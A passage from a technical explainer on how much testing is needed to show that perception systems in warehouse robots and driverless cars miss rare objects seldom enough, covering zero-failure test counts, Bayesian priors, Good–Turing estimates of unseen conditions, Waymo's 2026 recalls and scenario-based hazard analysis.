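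The log is also biased if the robot's own detector compiled it. It leaves out the crouching people the detector missed, so exposure looks lowest where the detector is worst. A person counting crouching people in a sample of fixed-camera video would give a better figure. Exposure also changes with the work. If a new packing line drops small parts on the floor, people will crouch much more often.

### What counts as one test

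The zero-failure formula assumes independent tests, so a near-repeat of an earlier test doesn't count again. If a tester stages all 299 encounters with ten outfits, and the outfit decides whether the detector sees the person, the tester has only ten independent results. Ten results without a miss rule out a miss probability above 26%, but not one of 1%. To make the tests independent, the tester should draw the person, clothing, posture, position and light anew for each test. The mix should also match the site. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, likewise require software test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs in operation if the results are to be used for prediction.

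Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used real driving data to measure how much this matters. They tested whether a car detector that meets a performance target in one condition also meets it in another, such as rain. The target limits the share of accepted detections in a frame that are wrong, averaged over all frames. A wrong detection can be a box with no car in it or one that misjudges a car's position or size. The target doesn't cover misses, but the counting problem is the same for them.

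Each detector was an ensemble of four separately trained PointPillars networks, and an object counted as a detection only if at least three of them detected it. Patel and Jung calculated each detection's uncertainty either from how much the networks' boxes differed or from how low the networks' confidence was. The system rejected any detection whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

Patel and Jung selected a threshold on data from one condition and tested it unchanged on data from another. The conditions were near and far distance, clear weather and rain, and two datasets, each with its own detector. The datasets were KITTI and nuScenes, a larger set of driving recordings cut into scenes of about 20 seconds. From the test data they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections. A target limit is "applicable" in the new condition if the whole interval lies at or below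 it, "not applicable" if the whole interval lies above it, and "not determined" if the limit falls inside the interval. They fixed three target limits in advance, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and added looser ones of 5% and 10% for exploration.

They evaluated the data twice, once with each frame as an independent unit and once with each recorded sequence:

| | Frames | Recorded sequences |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI validation data | 3,769 | 45 |
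| nuScenes validation data | 6,019 | 150 |
| Outcomes that were applicable or not applicable, out of 240 | 168 | 5 |

At the 1% limit, the zero-failure formula requires 299 units to select a threshold. Testing that threshold requires another 368, more than for selection because the 5% error probability is split between the two ends of the interval. Neither dataset has that many sequences, so neither is large enough to show that any of the three target limits was met. The five decisive outcomes were all "applicable", at the exploratory limit of 10%. Rain was the worst case because its 24 daylight scenes left at most 12 for the test, and 12 scenes without an error can only rule out error rates above about 26%.

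Counting frames gave so many more decisions because it made the confidence intervals much narrower. A nuScenes scene contains about 40 annotated frames, half a second apart, which show mostly the same cars on the same road in the same weather. Treating them as 40 separate results shrinks the interval roughly sixfold, and an interval that narrow often lies entirely on one side of the limit. To check whether the way they had divided the data was the cause, Patel and Jung did a third run that kept each sequence whole, as in the stricter evaluation, but counted frames again. The "not applicable" outcomes that had been stable in the first evaluation came back, so the decisions depended on what they counted as a unit.

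Counted in frames, thresholds from near distance let through too many wrong detections at far distance, and thresholds from clear weather let through too many in rain, at least at the 10% limit. That may well be true, but the data can't support the stated error probability. The right number of units is also uncertain. It can't exceed the number of frames, but it could be even lower than the number of scenes, because several nuScenes scenes come from one continuous drive. The 240 outcomes aren't separate findings, since Patel and Jung repeated each comparison on five random divisions of the same recordings. They also tested only one type of detector on one class of object, and their nuScenes networks had only about half of the planned training.

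In the frame-level results, the transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections. The system thus rejected most of the real cars it had detected, and the vehicle's planning software never receives rejected detections. Patel and Jung therefore ask for a second target on missed objects, tested in the same way, which would be the main target for a warehouse robot.

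A warehouse tester can stage a crouching person more easily than someone who relies on road recordings can find one. Patel and Jung confirm that testers may record a rare condition more often than it occurs, as long as they test each condition separately. But encounters that the tester has used to tune the detection threshold don't count as tests. At the 1% limit, Patel and Jung's two figures add up to 667 encounters.

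### Testing by hours and miles alone

The tester could instead let the robots work normally and count dangerous misses. At one encounter in 10,000 hours, 299 encounters would take about 3 million hours. Twenty robots that each run 5,000 hours a year would need about 30 years. Staged tests are faster, but they support the claim only if the staged encounters resemble real ones and the exposure figure is right.

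Cars need much more testing, because fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the US research organisation RAND Corporation, made this argument well known. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the zero-failure formula requires 275 million miles without a death just to show that an automated car is no worse than a human driver. Demonstrating reliability could take hundreds of billions of miles in some cases, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing test fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the required miles.

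One objection is that testers should count a more frequent event. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, pointed out that RAND's own graph gives about 1 million miles for crashes of all kinds. A hundred cars could drive that in a year. Counting all crashes works for a claim about crashes in general, but it is weak evidence about rare conditions, because a car can avoid nearly all ordinary bumps and still fail to see a person lying in the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a similar objection to counting how often a test driver takes over. They doubt that near-accidents relate to accidents in the same way in difficult rare cases, and they add that a developer can collect easy miles on empty roads.

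In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure gives only a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate. They also showed that combining separately written programs doesn't avoid the need for this much testing, since proving that the programs fail independently would take just as much.

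Finding and fixing failures as they occur also has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report that after a command and control system had been tested for 6,380 units of running time, the expected time to the next failure was 289 units, so testing had taken 22 times as long as the failure-free period it predicted. After 74,364 units, the expected time had risen to 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times as long. Frequent faults show up early, and the ones that remain are rarer. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A developer who retrains a detector after each miss should expect similar diminishing returns, since the common causes of misses are fixed first.

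A repair can also introduce a new fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the count of test miles has to start again after any change to a car's planning software. Retraining a detector changes millions of numbers in the network at once, so the 299 clean tests of the old version don't automatically apply to the new one. The tests can be repeated on the new version, which is a good reason to stage them so that someone else can reproduce them.

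These papers mostly address limits far stricter than a warehouse needs. Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed to fail about once in 10 billion hours, while the crouching example allows one dangerous miss in a million hours. Their conclusion that the required testing is impossible therefore doesn't apply to every industrial claim, but it does apply to the 1,000 conditions if each has to meet its own share of the limit.

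### Whether earlier evidence can replace tests

All of these calculations leave out prior knowledge about the system, which is usually available from simulations, design reviews or similar products. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. "95% confidence" then means that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, given the prior and the results. In the earlier calculations, it meant that a bad system would pass at most 5% of the time.

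*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses a gamma prior with parameters α and β. After n tests with k hazardous events, the parameters become α + k and β + n, so β acts like a count of tests already run. With α = 1 and β = 200, a tester who needs about 300 tests without a hazardous event has to run only about 100, because the prior supplies the other 200. Whoever chooses β should be able to identify the evidence behind those 200 tests.

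Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that a complete distribution nearly always contains assumptions that nobody can justify. With few or no failures in the test, these assumptions can decide the result. Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, requires much less. The assessor states a probability θ that the system already meets an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the claim, and a floor below which the failure rate cannot lie. The method then takes the least favourable of all the priors that fit these statements. If the test has no failures, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the claimed limit p. After n clean tests, the confidence in the claim is

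θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For the crouching person, with a limit of 1 in 100 and an engineering goal of 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Prior probability θ that the goal is met | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 517 |
| 50% | 296 |
| 90% | 76 |
| 95% | 0 |

A 50% prior gives almost the same number of tests as the zero-failure formula. A strong prior cuts that number by three-quarters, and a weak one raises it. In the last row, the tester doesn't need to run any tests because the assessor was already 95% sure of something stricter than the claim. For automated cars, Zhao and colleagues calculated 69 million miles with θ at 90% and 476 million with θ at 10%, compared with 275 million under the RAND method. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible level.

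The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify a θ of 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be as good as intended. They mainly have in mind simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as a monitor that brings the car to a halt, because engineers can check those by conventional means. The question is hard to answer for a learned detector that has to detect a crouching person. To know that an earlier detector missed fewer than 1 in 10,000, someone would have had to test it in about 30,000 such encounters. Without that much data on several earlier detectors, a θ of 90% is little more than an opinion, and a developer who had the data would hardly need to save 223 tests on the next detector.

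The method has some protection against overconfidence. It never supports a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the test runs, and it is highly sensitive to failures. For one limit, Zhao and colleagues calculated that after a single death a car with θ at 90% needs 3.9 billion miles, while a neutral prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start, requires 1.15 billion. The strong prior stops helping because a death is hard to reconcile with a car that is supposedly a hundred times safer than a human driver. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to assessors who doubt that successive miles are independent.

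Zhao and colleagues also calculated how many more miles a car needs when it moves to a second city, or gets new software, after 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the car will be no less safe after the change, it needs none. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs about 19 million, and if 80% certain, about 170 million, which is well over twice what the first city required. Clean miles in the first city don't show whether the car will be less safe in the second. The same calculation applies to a robot that moves to another warehouse, where the light, the work clothes and the reasons for crouching may differ.

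## Estimating what testing has not yet encountered

A tester who has run enough tests without failure for every condition on a list still knows nothing about the conditions missing from it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, make a similar criticism of industry safety standards, which emphasise specifically identified hazards although driverless cars work in an open world. The missing conditions can be as ordinary as the yellow vests many warehouse workers wear every day. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or around construction zones.

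Engineers can't stage a test for a condition they haven't thought of, but they can use a good log of what a fleet has already encountered to estimate how often it will encounter something new.

### Two fleets with the same surprise rate

A surprise here is an encounter with a type of object or condition that nobody had listed and that the system handles unsafely. Suppose two fleets each meet a surprise once per 100 hours on average, but the surprises come from ten types in the first fleet and from 100,000 much rarer types in the second. Each fleet runs for 100,000 hours, as twenty robots do in a year, and its developers then fix how the system handles every surprise type it has met. A type that occurs r times per hour on average has a probability of 1 − e^(−rT) of appearing at least once in T hours.

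| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Rate of each type, per hour | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Surprises in 100,000 hours | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Average appearances of each type | 100 | 0.01 |
| Types met at least once | all 10 | about 995 |
| Average time between surprises after the repairs | no surprises left | 101 hours |

The second fleet's developers have made 995 perfect repairs but gained only one hour. The fleet would have to run for about 7 million hours to encounter half of the types.

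The argument comes from Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). In his example, a test fleet drives a billion miles and meets a surprise every million. If there are 100 types of surprise, the fleet sees each about ten times. If there are 100,000, it sees only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman calls the second case heavy-tailed, meaning that there are so many rare types that their combined probability stays large. When surprises are heavy-tailed, *drive, fail, fix* is a poor way to make a system safe, as *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) also warns.

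The arithmetic doesn't show which hypothetical fleet a real fleet resembles, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. Most fleets are probably a mixture. If half of the surprises come from five common types and half from 50,000 rare ones, the first year's repairs double the time between surprises to about 202 hours. The second year's repairs add only about two hours. Littlewood and Strigini reported a similar diminishing return for software testing.

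### The Good–Turing estimate

Both fleets log about 1,000 surprises in the first year, but the logs look very different. In the first fleet's log, every type appears about 100 times. In the second's, about 990 of the 995 types appear exactly once. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed an estimate that uses this difference, and ecologists use it to judge how much of a habitat's wildlife they have yet to record. If a log contains N encounters, and N₁ types appear in it exactly once, then

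chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N.

For the second fleet this gives 990/1,000, or 99%, and for the first it gives practically zero.

The estimate works without knowing how many types exist. Suppose type i makes up a share pᵢ of all encounters. The chance that the last of N encounters is the first of its type is the sum, over all types, of

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1).

A type appears exactly once if it turns up in one of the N encounters and in none of the others. The expected number of such types is therefore the sum of

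N × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1),

which is N times the first sum. Dividing N₁ by N thus estimates the chance that the last encounter in the log was new. For a long log, the chance for the next encounter is almost the same.

Suppose a warehouse log covers 10,000 encounters, this time including all the ordinary ones that the robots handled well. If 40 types appear exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. The standard error is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂) / N, where N₂ is the number of types that appear exactly twice. With 15 such types, the 95% interval runs from about 0.24% to 0.56%. A tester can check the result by closing the list of types and logging further encounters. If 3,000 independent encounters include no new type, the zero-failure formula limits the share of encounters that involve unlisted types to about 0.1%.

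If the 10,000 encounters took 20,000 hours, the robots meet a new type about once in 500 hours. A site that tolerates one missed encounter in a million hours could then allow the detector to miss at most 1 in 2,000 of these new types, even if it never missed anything familiar. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't measure how often the detector would miss them, and many new objects, such as a large crate in an unusual colour, are easy to detect.

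The 40 types that appeared only once offer some evidence on this because they are the closest available substitute for types that have never appeared. If the detector found all 40, and nobody had trained or tuned it on them, the result rules out a miss probability above about 7%. If we treat the rate of one new type in 500 hours as exact, this supports a limit of about one missed new type in 7,000 hours, but the site's criterion is more than a hundred times stricter.

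The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a type. If the log uses only "person", "vehicle" and "thing", no type appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. If each combination of clothing, posture and lighting is a separate type, nearly every encounter is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. Ideally, a type would contain encounters that the detector handles alike, but nobody knows these groups in advance. Testers have to fix the definition before they count, and a cautious tester would report estimates for both a coarse and a fine definition.

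The estimate also assumes that encounters are independent and that the future resembles the log. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which nobody had foreseen and which are absent from many data sets. No count of once-seen types in an older log would have predicted them. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, list floods, blizzards, clock changes and Halloween costumes as surprises that affect many vehicles at once. If a burst sack covers an aisle in plastic granules and five robots drive up to it that afternoon, a log that counts every encounter records the type five times. The type is then excluded from N₁ even though the spill happened once, so the estimate is too low. The tester has to count independent occasions, as with staged tests.

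With these precautions, the estimate could help developers meet part of ISO 21448. Abrecht and colleagues note that the standard requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring vehicles in the field. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, doubt that developers can always validate this risk. If the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour follow a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of them before release may cost more than any developer can afford. A high Good–Turing estimate late in a test campaign would be a warning sign of this problem.

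### The curse of rarity

Rare types are also hard to learn from when they appear. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, attribute this to how neural networks train. Each training step adjusts the network's parameters using the average of the corrections calculated from a batch of examples. Liu and Feng assume that only a small share ρ of the examples, such as crashes and near-crashes, contributes to this average in the long run. The corrections from ordinary driving cancel out over many batches but add noise to each one.

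They compare the usual average with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary example to zero. Both are right on average, but the usual one is far noisier:

variance with all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with rare examples only.

If one example in a million is safety-critical, the variance is at least a million times larger. Since the variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, the usual method needs a million times as many examples for the same precision. Liu and Feng say that most research on unbalanced image data deals with ratios of around 100 to 1, whereas the ratio in driving may be a million to 1.

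The factor 1/ρ depends on the assumption that corrections from ordinary examples are typically as large as those from critical ones. Liu and Feng consider this plausible mainly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. If an empty road produced almost no correction in a trained network, the penalty would be much smaller. Their argument is theoretical and they measured no real system, but it gives a reason to doubt that training on more ordinary driving will help a network learn about rare events.

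Their first remedy is to train the network only on the rare events. A developer then has to decide which events to include, and crashes are not enough because the network also has to learn from near misses. The remedy does not help with events that a robot drove past without anyone noticing.

### Releasing a system with an unmeasured remainder

Koopman and Wagner describe a hypothetical test campaign with 10 million miles on the road and 100 million miles of recorded data, which feed 10 billion miles of simulation. A type of object that occurs on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road test. Simulating 10 billion miles doesn't reduce these chances if the simulation is built from the same recordings.

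Koopman and Wagner propose that developers release a car once the evidence gives reason to expect that it will be acceptably safe, even if the uncertainty is still large, and then use data from operation to reduce that uncertainty. In return, developers would have to follow rigorous engineering practice, investigate near misses without waiting for crashes, and maintain a culture in which staff report problems. Koopman and Wagner rule out releasing a car that its developer suspects is unacceptably dangerous, or setting low initial standards on the grounds that later updates will fix the faults. The public still bears the risk that the expectation is wrong.

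Field data are useful even to the second fleet. Its repairs achieve almost nothing, but its operator can use the 1,000 surprises to estimate the total rate to within about 6%, without knowing their types. If the rate is too dangerous, the operator can restrict the system. This works less well when surprises are clustered. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that many vehicles may fail in the same way before anyone can produce a fix, and they compare this to an attack on a previously unknown security flaw.

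Koopman argues in a more recent essay that robotaxi companies will not catch enough rare cases in the foreseeable future and already depend on remote assistants to handle them. This only works if the car recognises that it needs help, which is difficult because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant then needs enough information, time and control to resolve the situation, and can still make a mistake. A power cut may also leave hundreds of cars needing help at once, when there are only enough assistants for a few.

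### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows how operating a large fleet reveals problem conditions. It filed four recalls in 2026 over floods, freeway closures and police hand signals. The recalls covered 3,791 vehicles in May and 4,488 in November. US manufacturers must report such defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, even if the repair is only a software update.

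| Event in 2026 | Reported behaviour | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, 20 April | Detected the water, slowed down and drove on | Failure to act |
| Six freeway closures in Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Did not recognise ramp-closure signs | Failure to perceive |
| Seven entries into closed lanes near San Francisco, 18 May | Drove between the cones | Perception, priorities or both |
| Officer directing traffic, 8 May | Stopped, lost sight of the officer and moved off | Failure to retain an instruction |
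| Eleven closed-lane incidents, 1 October to 9 November | Entered closed freeway lanes | Cause not reported |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo writes that an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The event happened in San Antonio, Texas, according to Transport Topics (2026). A better water detector alone would not have stopped the car, although Waymo doesn't state whether the software had judged the depth correctly. The same day, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent fix.

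The construction-zone filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers both kinds of failure. In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs that they did not recognise. Waymo attributes the events near San Francisco to the cars prioritising avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, so it is unclear how many of the seven were perception failures. The update addressed both possibilities and also makes cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

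The problem recurred on 5 November, when three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents followed corrective actions for similar ones in May, CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

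Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed lanes, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven such incidents, for which Waymo had no permanent remedy yet. Waymo attributes them to unusual circumstances, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other recall concerns a collision on 8 May. The most detailed account is in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news item that deserves some caution. According to this account, a car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, but moved off after crossing traffic hid the officer, and hit another vehicle. If that account is right, the software perceived the signal but did not keep it in memory, much as Uber's software discarded the earlier positions of the woman in Tempe.

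An earlier recall is a better example of a missed rare object than any of these. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reported that Waymo's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024 because the software sometimes failed to detect thin barriers such as chains and gates. Chains across aisles are also common in warehouses.

The recalls are limited evidence for a heavy tail. The flood came four years after March 2022, the earliest production date in the filing, which suggests that some dangerous conditions take a long time to appear. At least in California, some of the freeway conditions were new to Waymo's robotaxis because the company had widened the operating domain. The cars had begun using freeways there only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Waymo's filings also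 count failures without stating how often its cars handled a flood or closure correctly, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

The closures show how hard it is to define a type. The thirteen events in the June filing fell on only three dates, and counting them as thirteen independent encounters would make the condition look thoroughly familiar. The November incidents could mean that the June repair failed, or that "closed freeway lane" covers many layouts and the repair fixed only some of them. Repairs do fail, as in the case of the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. NHTSA is investigating those violations, most of which came after the company said it had deployed a remedy.

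Potter relays Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) adds an analysis of federal data in which the crash rate per million miles is falling, although accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. This record is relevant to the risk from unlisted hazards because it includes crashes from every cause. But, like any crash count, it is weak evidence about rare, severe events that may not have happened yet. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the eleven closed-lane incidents of the autumn. Even if all eleven were independent, that would rule out only a collision probability above about 24% per incident, at 95% confidence.

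## Building a catalogue of scenarios and rare conditions

Waymo learned about some of these conditions only when its cars encountered them. Car developers use scenario-based testing to find as many as possible before release. They catalogue the situations a car may meet and test the car in each one, in simulation, on a track or on the road.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios inside a car's ODD by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the resulting four areas:

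| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Suppose a car's camera fails to detect pedestrians in low sun. Until someone notices, this scenario is unknown and hazardous. Discovering it makes it known but no less dangerous. It becomes known and not hazardous only when the developer addresses it, for example by adding a radar or keeping the car off certain roads at that hour. Waymo similarly kept its cars off roads at risk of flooding.

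Staged tests can measure the risk in area 2, whereas area 3 calls for estimates such as Good–Turing.

The four areas apply to one version of one system. Low sun may not matter to a car that also has radar, and retraining a network can make a harmless scenario hazardous again. The number of scenarios in an area is a poor measure of risk because some occur far more often than others.

### One scenario at three levels of detail

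ISO defines a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings and a scenario as a sequence of scenes shaped by actions and events. Developers commonly describe a scenario at three levels. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, a logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter one value so that someone can run the scenario as a test. The following example uses invented values.

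| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car drives along a two-lane road. A ladder lies across its lane, partly hidden behind a parked van. |
| Logical | Speed 30 to 100 km/h; ladder comes into view 30 to 120 metres ahead; 10% to 80% of it hidden; light 5 to 50,000 lux |
| Concrete | Speed 80 km/h; ladder comes into view 60 metres ahead; 40% of it hidden; light 400 lux |

If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 35 metres to stop from 80 km/h. In the concrete scenario, this leaves 25 metres, or about 1.1 seconds, to detect the ladder and react. At 100 km/h, the braking distance is 55 metres, so if the ladder comes into view 30 metres ahead, the car hits it however good its detector is. A test with those values could show that the car should pass parked vans more slowly, but it would be useless for comparing detectors.

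The ranges don't show how often each value occurs. If a car fails in 5% of concrete scenarios drawn evenly from the ranges, its failure rate on the road could be much higher or lower. To estimate that rate, the tester also needs to know how often each combination of speed, distance and light level occurs.

### Finding triggering conditions by analysis

Someone has to think of a rare object, such as a ladder, before it can be added to the catalogue. In hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed in the early 1970s, a team goes through possible deviations systematically by combining an item, a parameter and a guide word. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve (item) with too much (guide word) flow (parameter). The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation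 and for ways to prevent harm.

CV-HAZOP adapts this method to computer vision. Its items cover each stage from the scene to the result: light sources, the air or other medium, objects, the camera and the software. Combining "object", "reflectivity" and "less" might lead a team to think of a dark ladder on wet asphalt. Combining "object", "colour" and "other than expected" might have led Koopman's colleagues to think of the yellow clothing their perception system had trouble with.

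*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) warns that the method's success depends greatly on the analysts and that the number of combinations explodes if they consider too many deviations. A list of 200 deviations contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. No team will discuss them all, so the catalogue can easily omit a condition that combines a dark ladder, a wet road and oncoming headlights.

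System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also relies on human reasoning and guide words, but it starts from a diagram of who or what controls the system, as *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) explains. For each command, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if the controller

- doesn't give the command when it should,
- gives it when it shouldn't,
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
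- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

They then look for ways in which this could happen. For the driverless forklift in Washington State, asking about wrongly given commands reveals that the vehicle could resume its task while someone is under the forks. A list of things that disturb cameras and laser scanners would probably not include this. For the Tempe crash, asking about timing reveals Uber's one-second braking delay. STPA can identify "the controller doesn't know a person is there" as a danger, but analysts need other methods to find all the causes, such as the particular clothing or lighting that makes a detector miss someone.

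ISO 34502, a standard for the scenario-based safety evaluation of automated driving, includes an analysis of how each type of sensor can be disturbed. Analysts ask what can go wrong at the sensor, between the sensor and the object, and at the object. For a ladder, they might note that dirt on the lens blurs its image, that spray weakens the laser pulses, and that many pulses pass between the rungs. Each answer can become a parameter in a logical scenario. Because the analysis starts from physics, it can reveal conditions that no car has yet encountered. It is weaker on failures that come from training data, such as when a camera records a yellow vest clearly but the network misses the person wearing it.

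Two teams working separately can compare their lists to estimate how many conditions both have overlooked. Suppose one team lists 60 triggering conditions and the other 50, with 30 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's conditions. If it has also found half of all conditions, there are about 100. The two lists together contain 80, so both teams have missed about 20. But people with similar training tend to overlook the same things, which makes the lists overlap too much and the estimate too low.

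### Searching driving logs

Driving logs can contain conditions nobody thought of, but they are too long for people to watch in full. Developers therefore filter them automatically, and the filter's design determines which conditions can be found.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched its logs to build a public dataset of difficult driving. Most of the search rules use labels that Waymo's software generated automatically, such as the type, position and predicted path of each object. If the software never labelled a ladder on the road, a rule that looks for debris can't find it. Waymo also used Google's Gemini model to search the recordings for certain unusual objects. That search may not need the labels, but someone still has to choose which objects to look for.

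*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents another dataset, drawn from the logs of the car company Motional. Gemini scored the front-camera video of each clip from 1 to 10 for difficulty. A clip scored 5 or more only if something unusual had clearly changed the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake or change lane. This filter excludes many irrelevant oddities, but it would also reject a clip in which the car was driving itself, failed to detect a ladder and drove straight over it without changing its behaviour, which would be one of the most valuable clips in the log for a study of missed objects.

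Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, took nearly the opposite approach. Their software grouped laser-scanner points into solid objects and marked these in the camera image. It then removed background such as buildings, along with anything an existing detector had recognised. The remaining objects were solid, unrecognised and possibly in the way, and nobody had to name them in advance. This method can miss objects too, because the software first deleted all points at ground level, partly to exclude tin cans and small branches. That step could also remove a ladder lying flat.

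Li and colleagues tested their filter on unusual objects selected by hand. It found 64% of the large ones and 40% of the medium-sized ones, even though a box counted as a detection if it overlapped the object by only 30%. Human reviewers can only correct what the filter passes on, so the dataset probably leaves out many similar objects from the same logs.

| Dataset | Recordings searched | Left after the automatic filter | Kept after human review |
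|---|---|---|---|
| CODA, largest part | 1 million scenes | about 10% | about 0.1% |
| WOD-E2E, case study | 6.4 million miles | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| nuReasoning | over 100,000 clips, already prefiltered | at most about 24% | at most 20% |

The values in the last column range from 0.03% to 20% because the teams searched different material and defined difficulty differently, so the column doesn't measure how rare difficult situations are. For WOD-E2E, reviewers accepted about 30% of what the filter had found, but Xu and colleagues don't report how many difficult situations were in the 99.9% it rejected. The true share could therefore be well above 0.03%.

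Other teams define rarity by counting. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses a language model to extract scene elements from written descriptions and ranks them by how rarely they appear. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which presents 1,000 nine-second scenarios, partly defines rarity by comparison with nuScenes. It counts night driving as rare because 88% of the scenarios take place by day, even though night driving is common on real roads.

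### Measuring coverage

Testers need to know how much of the catalogue their tests have covered. ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary for this by sorting the attributes of a car's operational design domain (ODD) into scenery (such as road type), environmental conditions (such as rain and light), and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the car's own speed).

Suppose the ladder scenario has four attributes with three values each. There are 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations. Three tests are enough to include every single value once, but they leave out most pairs, such as a ladder at night. Pairwise testing requires every pair of values from different attributes to occur in at least one test. Nine tests achieve this:

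| Test | Object | Share hidden | Light | Road surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tyre | 10% | day | dry |
| 2 | tyre | 40% | dusk | wet |
| 3 | tyre | 70% | night | snowy |
| 4 | ladder | 10% | dusk | snowy |
| 5 | ladder | 40% | night | dry |
| 6 | ladder | 70% | day | wet |
| 7 | mattress | 10% | night | wet |
| 8 | mattress | 40% | day | snowy |
| 9 | mattress | 70% | dusk | dry |

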